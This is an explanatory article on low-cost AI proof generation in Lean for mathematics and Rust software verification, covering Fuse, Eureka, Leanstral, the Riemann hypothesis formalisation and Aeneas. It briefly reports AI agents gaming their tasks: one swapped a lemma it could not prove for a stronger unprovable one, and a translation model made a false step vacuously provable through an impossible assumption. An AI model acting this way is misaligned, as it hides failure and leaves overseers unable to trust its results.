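Project Numina built Fuse for formalising whole papers. A user uploads the papers, and AI agents draft a blueprint, an outline in ordinary mathematical language that links each definition and theorem to its Lean version. The user then asks a coordinating agent to do a task, such as completing the remaining lemmas in a file. It assigns the work to other agents, which write statements, review them, search Mathlib for existing results or look for proofs. Up to eight agents can look for proofs at once. A person has to approve the result before it joins the main version of the project.

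Because proof search accounted for most of the cost, Asher and colleagues tested whether cheap models could do it. They took 52 lemmas from four finished projects, on topics such as the finite Ramsey theorem and the fundamental group of the circle, and removed the proofs. Each model got one attempt per lemma, limited to 30 minutes. The cost per solved lemma includes the failed attempts.

| Model | Solved, of 52 | Hard lemmas solved, of 13 | Cost per solved lemma |
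|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo | 52 | 13 | $0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 12 | $0.421 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 51 | 12 | $0.162 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 12 | $0.526 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49 | 11 | $0.398 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 | 10 | $0.041 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45 | 10 | $0.218 |

A single run is not enough to distinguish 49 from 52, but the prices differ by a factor of 13. The study did not include Leanstral. "Hard" means the original proof was longer than 15 lines, so these are the routine gaps in a half-finished file. Most of the models could fill one for well under 50 cents.

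The Numina team also used Fuse on the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which says that a set containing a unit line segment in every direction must have full dimension. The work ran from May to early September. For the last two weeks, one researcher stopped using Fuse and directed new Claude models in parallel, producing two to five times as much Lean per day as a Fuse session had on another task. The finished project has about 650,000 lines, which would take about two months to read at 10,000 lines a day.

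### Eureka: proofs as a public service

Eureka takes a Lean file with `sorry` in place of each missing proof and fills in the proofs. In *EUREKA*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) run it at the Texas Advanced Computing Center with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model with no special training for Lean. The model can test up to 32 candidate steps in one call, using a pool of Lean processes that keep Mathlib loaded. It can also start up to eight helpers. If a run fails, a new one starts from the saved file and notes. Eureka returns a proof only after comparator has accepted it.

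The system proved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems at $0.17 each, while Leanstral proved 587 at about $4 each. Across eight benchmarks, the system proved 1,896 of 2,012 entries with tokens worth $307 at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, and the median solved entry took 40 minutes. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers told them that every statement was provable, an assurance a mathematician can't give about a new conjecture.

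The StochBench benchmark has 450 graduate-level targets about random processes. Eureka proved 111 of the 114 that use existing definitions, but only 243 of the 336 about objects that Mathlib does not define, whose properties the statements assume. The topics may also be harder, but Ganguly and colleagues suggest that missing definitions explain most of the gap. If so, the next priority in this field should be adding those definitions to the library.

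### Is either better than a free model?

Mistral's endpoint was hard to beat on price while it was open. Now users have to run Leanstral's weights on suitable hardware, and renting four H100s costs about $11 an hour. At that rate, Leanstral would have to solve about 65 Putnam problems an hour to match Eureka's average cost per problem.

Eureka comes closest to the hosted service that Mistral withdrew, but it is still a research alpha, and users need an approved account at the Texas centre. That probably suits an American university group better than a retired engineer. But Eureka's code is open source, so anyone can run it if they pay for the tokens and a machine to run Lean. Fuse also has a free desktop version, but it works through the user's own Claude Code or Codex account.

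For a mathematician with a list of stated lemmas and a few dollars, Eureka's software with a cheap paid model therefore looks like the better way to get many proofs. Leanstral's open weights are still attractive for unpublished work that must stay on local machines, though DeepSeek's model has open weights too.

### Proofs of what, exactly?

Cheap proofs leave someone to check that each formal statement says what it should, and mistakes are easy to miss even in a single line. This attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem compiles:

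```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : Nat, 2 < n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It needs the conditions `0 < x` and `0 < y`. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) uses nearly the same example.

A statement with impossible conditions is worse than a false one because it can be proved, often easily, even though the proof establishes nothing. In the Kakeya project, an agent proved a proposition that required a family of tubes to fill out a plank exactly, which is impossible. Earlier reviews had missed the error. Claude Fable 5.1 found it, so models can help check statements too, but people had found several other faulty statements in the same project. In one of those cases, an agent had failed to prove a lemma and replaced it with a stronger one that was unprovable.

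*LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model to check statements for changed quantifiers, extra assumptions and weakened conclusions. This is a sensible way to filter out errors, but it is not reliable enough to be the final check. Asher and colleagues report that an AI judge for Atlas, a large library from Meta, gave 5 out of 5 to a reduction that was a tautology. Experts spotted such problems within hours of Atlas's release.

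OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October shows how much a paper and its code can differ. Lean code came with 290 of the theorems, but in about 38 cases it did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. Though OpenAI had not claimed that it did, a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean" could easily have assumed so.

Sometimes the statement alone takes a lot of work. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib before anyone can begin a proof. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Axiom Math has proved it in 43.1 million lines. Yet in mid-November Buzzard had not met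 anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He considered the successful proof the best evidence that the definitions were right.

### Code that nobody uses

Several of Lean's leading mathematicians argue that correct code can still be nearly worthless. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) describe a project on packing spheres in eight dimensions, for which the company Math, Inc. had produced a machine-written proof. The project team tried to clean up the code but found it easier to start over, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues also expect Claude's 13 million lines on Fermat to have little lasting value.

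They reason that nobody seriously doubted these theorems, so a formal version is useful only if people can build on it. That depends on well-chosen definitions, sensible organisation and someone to maintain it as Lean changes. Cheap proofs help with the maintenance, since a model can repair a broken lemma for cents, but they don't help a field choose between competing definitions.

Tau Ceti is an attempt to produce that kind of library with machines. According to Lean's website, people write the roadmaps, and AI systems write and review the code, which builds on Mathlib. The definitions behind Axiom's classification theorem are in Tau Ceti, so a lack of human checking there affects every later result that uses them.

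### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and gives the best possible bounds on how the prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without an accompanying paper.

Volunteers certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. They could work quickly partly because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted years earlier, so nobody had to argue about 10,000 lines of new definitions.

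Understanding the announced proof is taking longer. An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components. The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a function called zeta, the points where it equals zero, lie on a particular line. The hard part of the argument is an upper bound on certain sums over primes. A zero to the right of the line would push the sums above the bound, so there can't be one. A known symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left.

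Mathematicians know that second half well, but not the bound. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses in classical language and proves none of them outright. Lean has checked the whole argument, so the unproved hypotheses are not a gap in the proof, but they show how much remains to be explained.

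The code offered readers little help. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the more than 175,000 files contained comments. The final argument needed just 6.6% of the material. The rest built the tools, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. Volunteers tried to shorten the code by deleting unused parts, but could remove only about 8%, and their version never compiled.

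On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a complete rewrite in about 76,000 lines. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine. The new version takes one or two hours on a computer with 12 cores and 24 GB of memory, if Mathlib is already built. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same five theorems, and six checkers accepted it.

So machines can tidy machine-written proofs far faster than volunteers could. But the same team also released an edition for human readers, with documentation and a guide, that has about 300,000 lines. The shortest proof is not the most readable one, and neither is yet an explanation that a number theorist could give at a blackboard. In Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a round-up of reactions, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years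 to distil the ideas.

### What checked proofs free people to do

If machines write and check the proofs, mathematicians have more time for definitions, explanations and new questions. They can also rely on results they do not yet understand. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability".

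Checking also finds mistakes. Axiom's team discovered a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems behind the classification and had to prove it another way. OpenAI has retracted three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of them had come with Lean code. Buzzard says he is 99.9% sure of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but he is less confident in parts of the surrounding literature. He hopes that automatic formalisation will expose what papers take for granted as "known to the experts" and make refereeing much less painful.

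Some mathematicians already use AI and Lean to verify and improve their papers. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how he does this and links to instructions that others can follow if they subscribe to a frontier AI model. A free model that could do the same job would let considerably more mathematicians work this way, but Leanstral's score on PhD-level algebra suggests that it would need a lot of help with research papers.

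The reply is strongest in Taylor's situation, where the author already understands the argument and wants to know whether it holds. Lean then saves work for the author, the referee and anyone who later relies on the theorem. When a machine finds the argument, Lean saves less work. With Lean, number theorists did not have to referee the Riemann proof line by line, but they still have to work out why the result is true, and for now they are working from a 265-page draft and several hundred thousand lines of code.

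## What cheap proofs offer software engineers

Mistral used Leanstral 1.5 to prove that a common data structure stays fast as it grows, and to search 57 open-source repositories for bugs. The search raised 47 alarms, of which 11 pointed to real bugs. Many of the rest probably came from wrong guesses about what the code should do. By October, newer models could prove almost any correct statement about a short program for about a dollar, so the harder part is choosing which statement to prove.

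### Counting steps in a balanced tree

A binary search tree keeps its entries in order by placing smaller keys to the left of each entry and larger keys to the right. A search starts at the top and goes down one level at a time, so its speed depends on the tree's height. If the keys arrive in ascending order, a simple tree becomes a chain with one level per entry, so a million entries take up a million levels. An AVL tree avoids this by rearranging entries whenever the two sides below an entry differ in height by more than one level.

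To prove how long such code takes, the programmer makes it count its own steps. This toy search returns its answer together with the number of entries it visited:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | empty
  | node (left : Tree) (key : Nat) (right : Tree)

def find (x : Nat) : Tree → Bool × Nat
  | .empty => (false, 0)
  | .node l k r =>
    if x = k then (true, 1)
    else
      let (found, steps) := if x < k then find x l else find x r
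      (found, steps + 1)
```

The number of steps never exceeds the height. An empty tree has height 0 and takes 0 steps. For any other tree, if the claim holds for both subtrees, it holds for the whole tree, because the search visits the top entry and then at most one subtree, and the whole tree is one level taller than its taller subtree. This style of argument, which follows the shape of the data, is called structural induction.

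Leanstral did the same for insertion and deletion, where rebalancing creates many more cases. The code tracked its step count in a wrapper called TimeM, which the model had to unfold layer by layer to reach the calculations inside. Mistral AI reports a bound for insertion of 48 steps per level of height plus a constant, which it describes as almost tight. This is the proof that took 2.7 million tokens.

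The proof also had to connect the height to the number of entries. In the textbook argument, the AVL tree of height h with the fewest entries has a top entry, a smallest possible subtree of height h − 1 and another of height h − 2:

```
N(0) = 0,  N(1) = 1
N(h) = N(h − 1) + N(h − 2) + 1
```

This gives N(28) = 832,039 and N(29) = 1,346,268, so a tree with a million entries has at most 28 levels. An insertion then takes at most 28 × 48 = 1,344 steps plus the constant. For a billion entries, the limits are 42 levels and 2,016 steps.

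Such a guarantee is most useful when strangers choose the keys, because no sequence of keys, even one chosen maliciously, can make an insertion exceed the bound. But TimeM counts only the steps the programmer marked. If someone forgot the `+ 1` in the toy search, Lean would accept a proof that every search takes at most one step. Steps also differ in duration, since fetching a value from main memory can take a hundred times as long as adding two numbers. And a function that discarded the new entry would still meet the bound, so an engineer would want a separate proof that insertion adds the entry.

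At the parent model's prices, 2.7 million tokens would cost about $1.60 if they were all output, or perhaps $8 if we also count the input that is resent throughout a long session. Either amount would pay for only a few minutes of a specialist's time.

### How Aeneas turns Rust into Lean

For the bug search, Mistral used a tool called Aeneas to translate ordinary code into Lean. Aeneas works on programs written in Rust, a language popular for fast, security-sensitive software. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes the process. A companion tool called Charon first simplifies the Rust compiler's own version of the program, and Aeneas then turns the result into Lean functions.

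Rust programs change values in memory, while Lean functions only compute results from their inputs. Aeneas therefore turns a function that changes a value into one that takes the old value and returns the new one. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is safe because Rust's ownership rules prevent any other part of the program from accessing the value in the meantime. Aeneas also turns loops into functions that call themselves.

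Numbers need care too, because a Rust integer has a fixed size and Lean's natural numbers do not. Every arithmetic operation in the translation returns `ok` with a value, `fail` if the Rust program would stop with an error, or `div` if it would run forever. A simplified version looks like this:

```lean
inductive Result (α : Type) where
  | ok (value : α)
  | fail
  | div

def addOne (n : Nat) : Result Nat :=
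  if n + 1 < 2^64 then .ok (n + 1) else .fail
```

Here `addOne 7` is `ok 8`, but adding one to the largest 64-bit number gives `fail`. Proving that a program never stops with an error means proving that no permitted input leads to `fail`.

### A bug search that guesses the intent

After Aeneas had translated a repository, Leanstral inferred what the code should do and wrote properties to match. It had four attempts to prove each property. If all four failed, it had four more to prove the negation, meaning that some input violates the property. The second round matters because failing to prove a property may only mean that the model was not good enough, whereas proving the negation shows that the property is false for the translated code.

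Of the 47 violated properties, 11 (23%) pointed to real bugs, 5 of which nobody had reported on GitHub. If a maintainer needed half an hour to judge each violation, she would spend 23.5 hours on all 47, or almost five hours for each previously unreported bug. That would be worthwhile for a payment system but not for a hobby project.

An alarm can be false even though its proof is valid. Suppose a program hands out ticket numbers and deliberately starts again at 0 after 255. The model reads the code and infers that each ticket number should be larger than the last:

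```lean
def next (n : Nat) : Nat := (n + 1) % 256

theorem not_always_larger : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, n < next n :=
  fun h => absurd (h 255) (by decide)
```

Lean correctly accepts this because 255 wraps around to 0. But the program works as its author intended, and the theorem only disproves the model's guess.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the model writes a property that describes a bug instead of the intended behaviour, the faulty code satisfies it, the proof succeeds and the bug goes unreported. Mistral did not publish how many properties it tested or how many were neither proved nor disproved, so the share of bugs the pipeline missed is unknown. Running the pipeline on repositories with known bugs would give an estimate.

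False alarms are easy to expose, since anyone can run the original program on the offending input. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, makes this point about bug reports in general. A person can check a report of one failure, while a claim about every input depends on definitions that are much harder to review. An unreliable model can therefore still be useful for finding bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts.

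### The overflow in varinteger

Mistral describes one of the bugs in detail. It is in varinteger, a small Rust library that stores integers in as few bytes as possible. Docs.rs' *Crate varinteger* lists functions for both unsigned and signed 64-bit integers. The signed ones use zigzag encoding, which gives numbers close to zero small codes whatever their sign. The documentation of a similar module, Docs.rs' *Module zigzag*, gives the mapping:

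| Signed number | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored as | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

An even code n decodes to n/2, and an odd code n decodes to −(n + 1)/2, so 3 decodes to −2. The largest 64-bit code, 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, is odd and should decode to −9,223,372,036,854,775,808, the smallest signed 64-bit integer.

The library's `sign` function computes `value + 1`, which for this code is 2⁶⁴, one more than the largest number 64 bits can hold. The program crashes in debug mode, which developers use for testing. In release mode, the sum wraps around to 0, and halving and negating it still gives 0, so the most negative number silently becomes zero. Computing −(`value`/2) − 1 instead, with the division rounded down, gives the right answer without overflow.

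According to Mistral, testing and fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, would typically miss this bug. Random 64-bit numbers would almost certainly miss it, since only one in 18 quintillion triggers the crash. But experienced testers also try the largest and smallest values, and a single such test would have caught it.

The bug was in *varinteger*, a library whose catalogue page on Lib.rs listed 94 lines of code, about 2,000 downloads a month and no release since July 2018. Thirteen other packages used it. Nobody would pay a specialist to verify a library like that, but open-source software depends on a great many of them.

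### What stays outside the proof

An engineer has to take more on trust to show that code is correct than to find bugs in it, starting with the translation of the code into a formal language. Tolmach and Klaus warn that when a language model does the translation, the result is the model's interpretation of the program, which may leave out an error path. In one test they cite, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd's version of the Raft protocol and got essentially the description from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code.

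Aeneas is a better foundation because it follows fixed rules, so correcting a faulty rule corrects every translation that uses it. Serbanuta and colleagues also tested their version on 19,555 cases, and the translated programs gave the same results as the Rust originals every time. However, the cases came from only 105 of their 1,007 programs.

Aeneas handles only safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler enforces the ownership rules. According to slides from Lean, about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust packages come from unsafe code. A Google team is building a tool that lets developers write Lean specifications for unsafe code in the code's comments. For now, an engineer who relies on Aeneas alone leaves the riskiest code unverified.

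The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, can also introduce errors. Even a correct compiler can produce different programs from the same source, as varinteger's debug and release modes show. Aeneas treats an overflow as `fail`, which matches the crash in debug mode. A proof that `fail` never happens covers both modes, but if an overflow does happen, Aeneas's translation does not describe what the release version does next.

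A proof about a function also usually assumes that memory does not run out and that the hardware works. Proving facts about the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler, but Keles points out that the proof then relies on formal models of the processor and of how Linux runs a process.

### Is a specification easier to review than code?

For some programs, the statement being proved is clearly easier to read than the code. Lean's slides describe how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. An engineer can read that statement in a minute, while zlib has thousands of lines. But the statement leaves a lot out. A program that never compressed anything could satisfy it, and so could one whose files no other software could open.

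For other programs the specification is as long as the code. One program that Serbanuta and colleagues verified reverses the digits of an integer and returns 0 if the result does not fit in 32 bits. Their specification is longer than the program and builds up the answer digit by digit in much the same way. Someone who misunderstood the task could easily make the same mistake in both. The specification still has the advantage of calculating with numbers of unlimited size, so its own arithmetic can't overflow.

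Results on VeriContest, the benchmark those programs come from, also suggest that specifications are harder to write than code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a description 92% of the time on its first try, but a correct specification only 48% of the time. A person may still spot an error in a specification that a model got wrong, since reviewing is a different skill from writing. Relying on another model to do that review is risky. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in machine-written specifications for Rust programs.

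They also cite tests of models that translate mathematics into Lean. One model was asked to translate the deliberately false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45). It declared x to be a natural number, which makes the assumption impossible and the false step therefore provable. The models that were best at translating correct statements did this most. In a search for bugs, such translations would hide the errors one wants to find.

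Much of the difficulty comes from decisions that no prover can make. For a queue that several parts of a program share, Tolmach and Klaus ask whether the entries must come out in the order they went in, whether memory allocation can fail, and which operations must run without interruption. An engineer who writes a specification has to answer such questions early, which is useful even if no one finishes the proof.

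Keles adds that correctness gets harder to define the closer software is to its users. A database has a simple interface, and it is fairly clear what counts as a right answer, but no formula determines whether a screen layout is good. For clarity, he would like people to name the properties they have proved instead of saying "formally verified software."

### Loop invariants, by hand and by machine

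In May 2026, before Leanstral 1.5 came out, Klaus and colleagues published their account of verifying parts of two cryptographic systems, Plonky3 and RISC Zero, which let one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. A bug there can silently invalidate every such proof. People wrote some of the specifications by hand and took others from Lean libraries of cryptographic mathematics.

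The prover Aleph completed proofs of two theorems about a function that decides how far to shrink a problem in each round. One states that the function never exceeds a set maximum, and the other that it never overshoots the final target. Klaus and colleagues found that AI provers handled branching code and simple arithmetic well, but based this on only two completed proofs and some informal trials. People still had to choose the assumptions about outside code, find the right algebraic lemmas and supply the loop invariants.

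A loop invariant is a statement that is true before and after every pass through a loop and strong enough to imply the final result. The program that reverses digits, for example, keeps the digits still to process in `cur` and the reversed part in `res`, so for 123 the pairs `(cur, res)` are (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The invariant is that continuing from any of these pairs leads to the same answer, 321. Once someone has found the invariant, the rest of the proof is fairly routine.

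By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was finding such invariants by itself. It proved the digit-reversal theorem in about two minutes and 150 lines of Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues at the verification company Asymptotic used it on all 1,007 competition programs in VeriContest. Their tools translated the programs with a modified Aeneas and restated the benchmark's specifications as 1,325 theorems. The model proved every one in about 35 hours, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. A check similar to SafeVerify confirmed that the model had not altered the code or the statements.

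They also tried cheaper models, with these results:

| Model | Theorems attempted | Proved | Average cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | All 1,325 | 1,325 | $1.35 |
| GPT-6 Luna first, Opus 5.5 for its failures | All 1,325 | 1,325 | At least $0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low effort | The 50 that took Opus longest | 50 | $2.36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium effort | A sample of 10 | 10 | $0.48 |
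| Claude Haiku 4.5, all effort settings | The same sample | 0 | – |

The benchmark's creators had called proof generation the bottleneck because GPT-5.5 managed only 14% of the proofs on its first try, without feedback. They used Verus, a different verifier for Rust. When Serbanuta and colleagues let Opus 5.5 revise its Verus proofs, it completed 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. The improvement therefore came mostly from a newer model and the chance to try again, so engineers can benefit without using Lean. The published Verus proofs may have helped Opus 5.5, since they were public before its release, but the Lean proofs did not exist until Asymptotic's agents wrote them.

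Competition programs are short, self-contained and come with a clear task, which makes them easier to verify than most commercial code. The team still had to adapt 27 of the problems, for instance by replacing hash tables with simple lists or removing a calculation with decimal fractions. Ordinary Rust programs routinely use hash tables and decimal fractions. Experts also wrote the specifications, and Serbanuta and colleagues do not yet know how well their results carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specification from scratch.

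### No crashes in 123 libraries

Anthropic and the company Theorem avoided most of the specification problem in their October project by reusing fuzz tests, small programs that feed arbitrary data into a library to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the tests into theorems, so a test that had tried many inputs became a proof about all inputs up to a set size. Nearly everyone agrees that a library should not crash, so Claude, unlike Leanstral, did not have to guess what the library's developers wanted.

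The proofs cover 239 test programs from the 123 libraries, for inputs under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each compiled program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

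Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. This is much stronger evidence that formal proof can improve existing software than Mistral's 11 bugs were, although the project used a much larger model and presumably far more computing.

The guarantee is narrower than "123 verified libraries" suggests. A library that returned a wrong answer without crashing would pass, and the proofs don't cover functions that no test program calls. The proofs also apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, while most phones and servers use other chips and so run different machine code. An engineer who uses one of these libraries on an ordinary server benefits mainly from the bug fixes.

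In November, Google DeepMind went beyond crashes and verified cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal, again down to machine instructions but this time in Lean. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the company's agents wrote over three million lines of proof. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the figure at about 6.5 million and notes that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

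### Who uses these tools at work

There is no public record of a company using Leanstral 1.5 in production. Mistral named no customers in its announcement and described the model as trained mainly for mathematics.

The tools around it are further along. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust and using Aeneas to verify the code as its engineers write it. "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," Son Ho of the SymCrypt team says in Lean's slides. Amazon uses algorithms with Lean proofs in a service that protects individuals' privacy in shared data. Asymptotic has run its verifier on packages for the Solana blockchain since June.

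Interest in formal verification is growing among ordinary engineers too. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, points to a large rise in Google searches for it over two years. He attributes the rise mainly to AI coding, for reasons much like Kleppmann's.

A company that wants to run Leanstral on its own machines should first test it on Rust code like its own, because neither of Mistral's two cases shows how often the model can prove a correct specification written by an engineer. The company also shouldn't assume that every small model is good enough, because Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to prove theorems that its successor proved for about 50 cents each.
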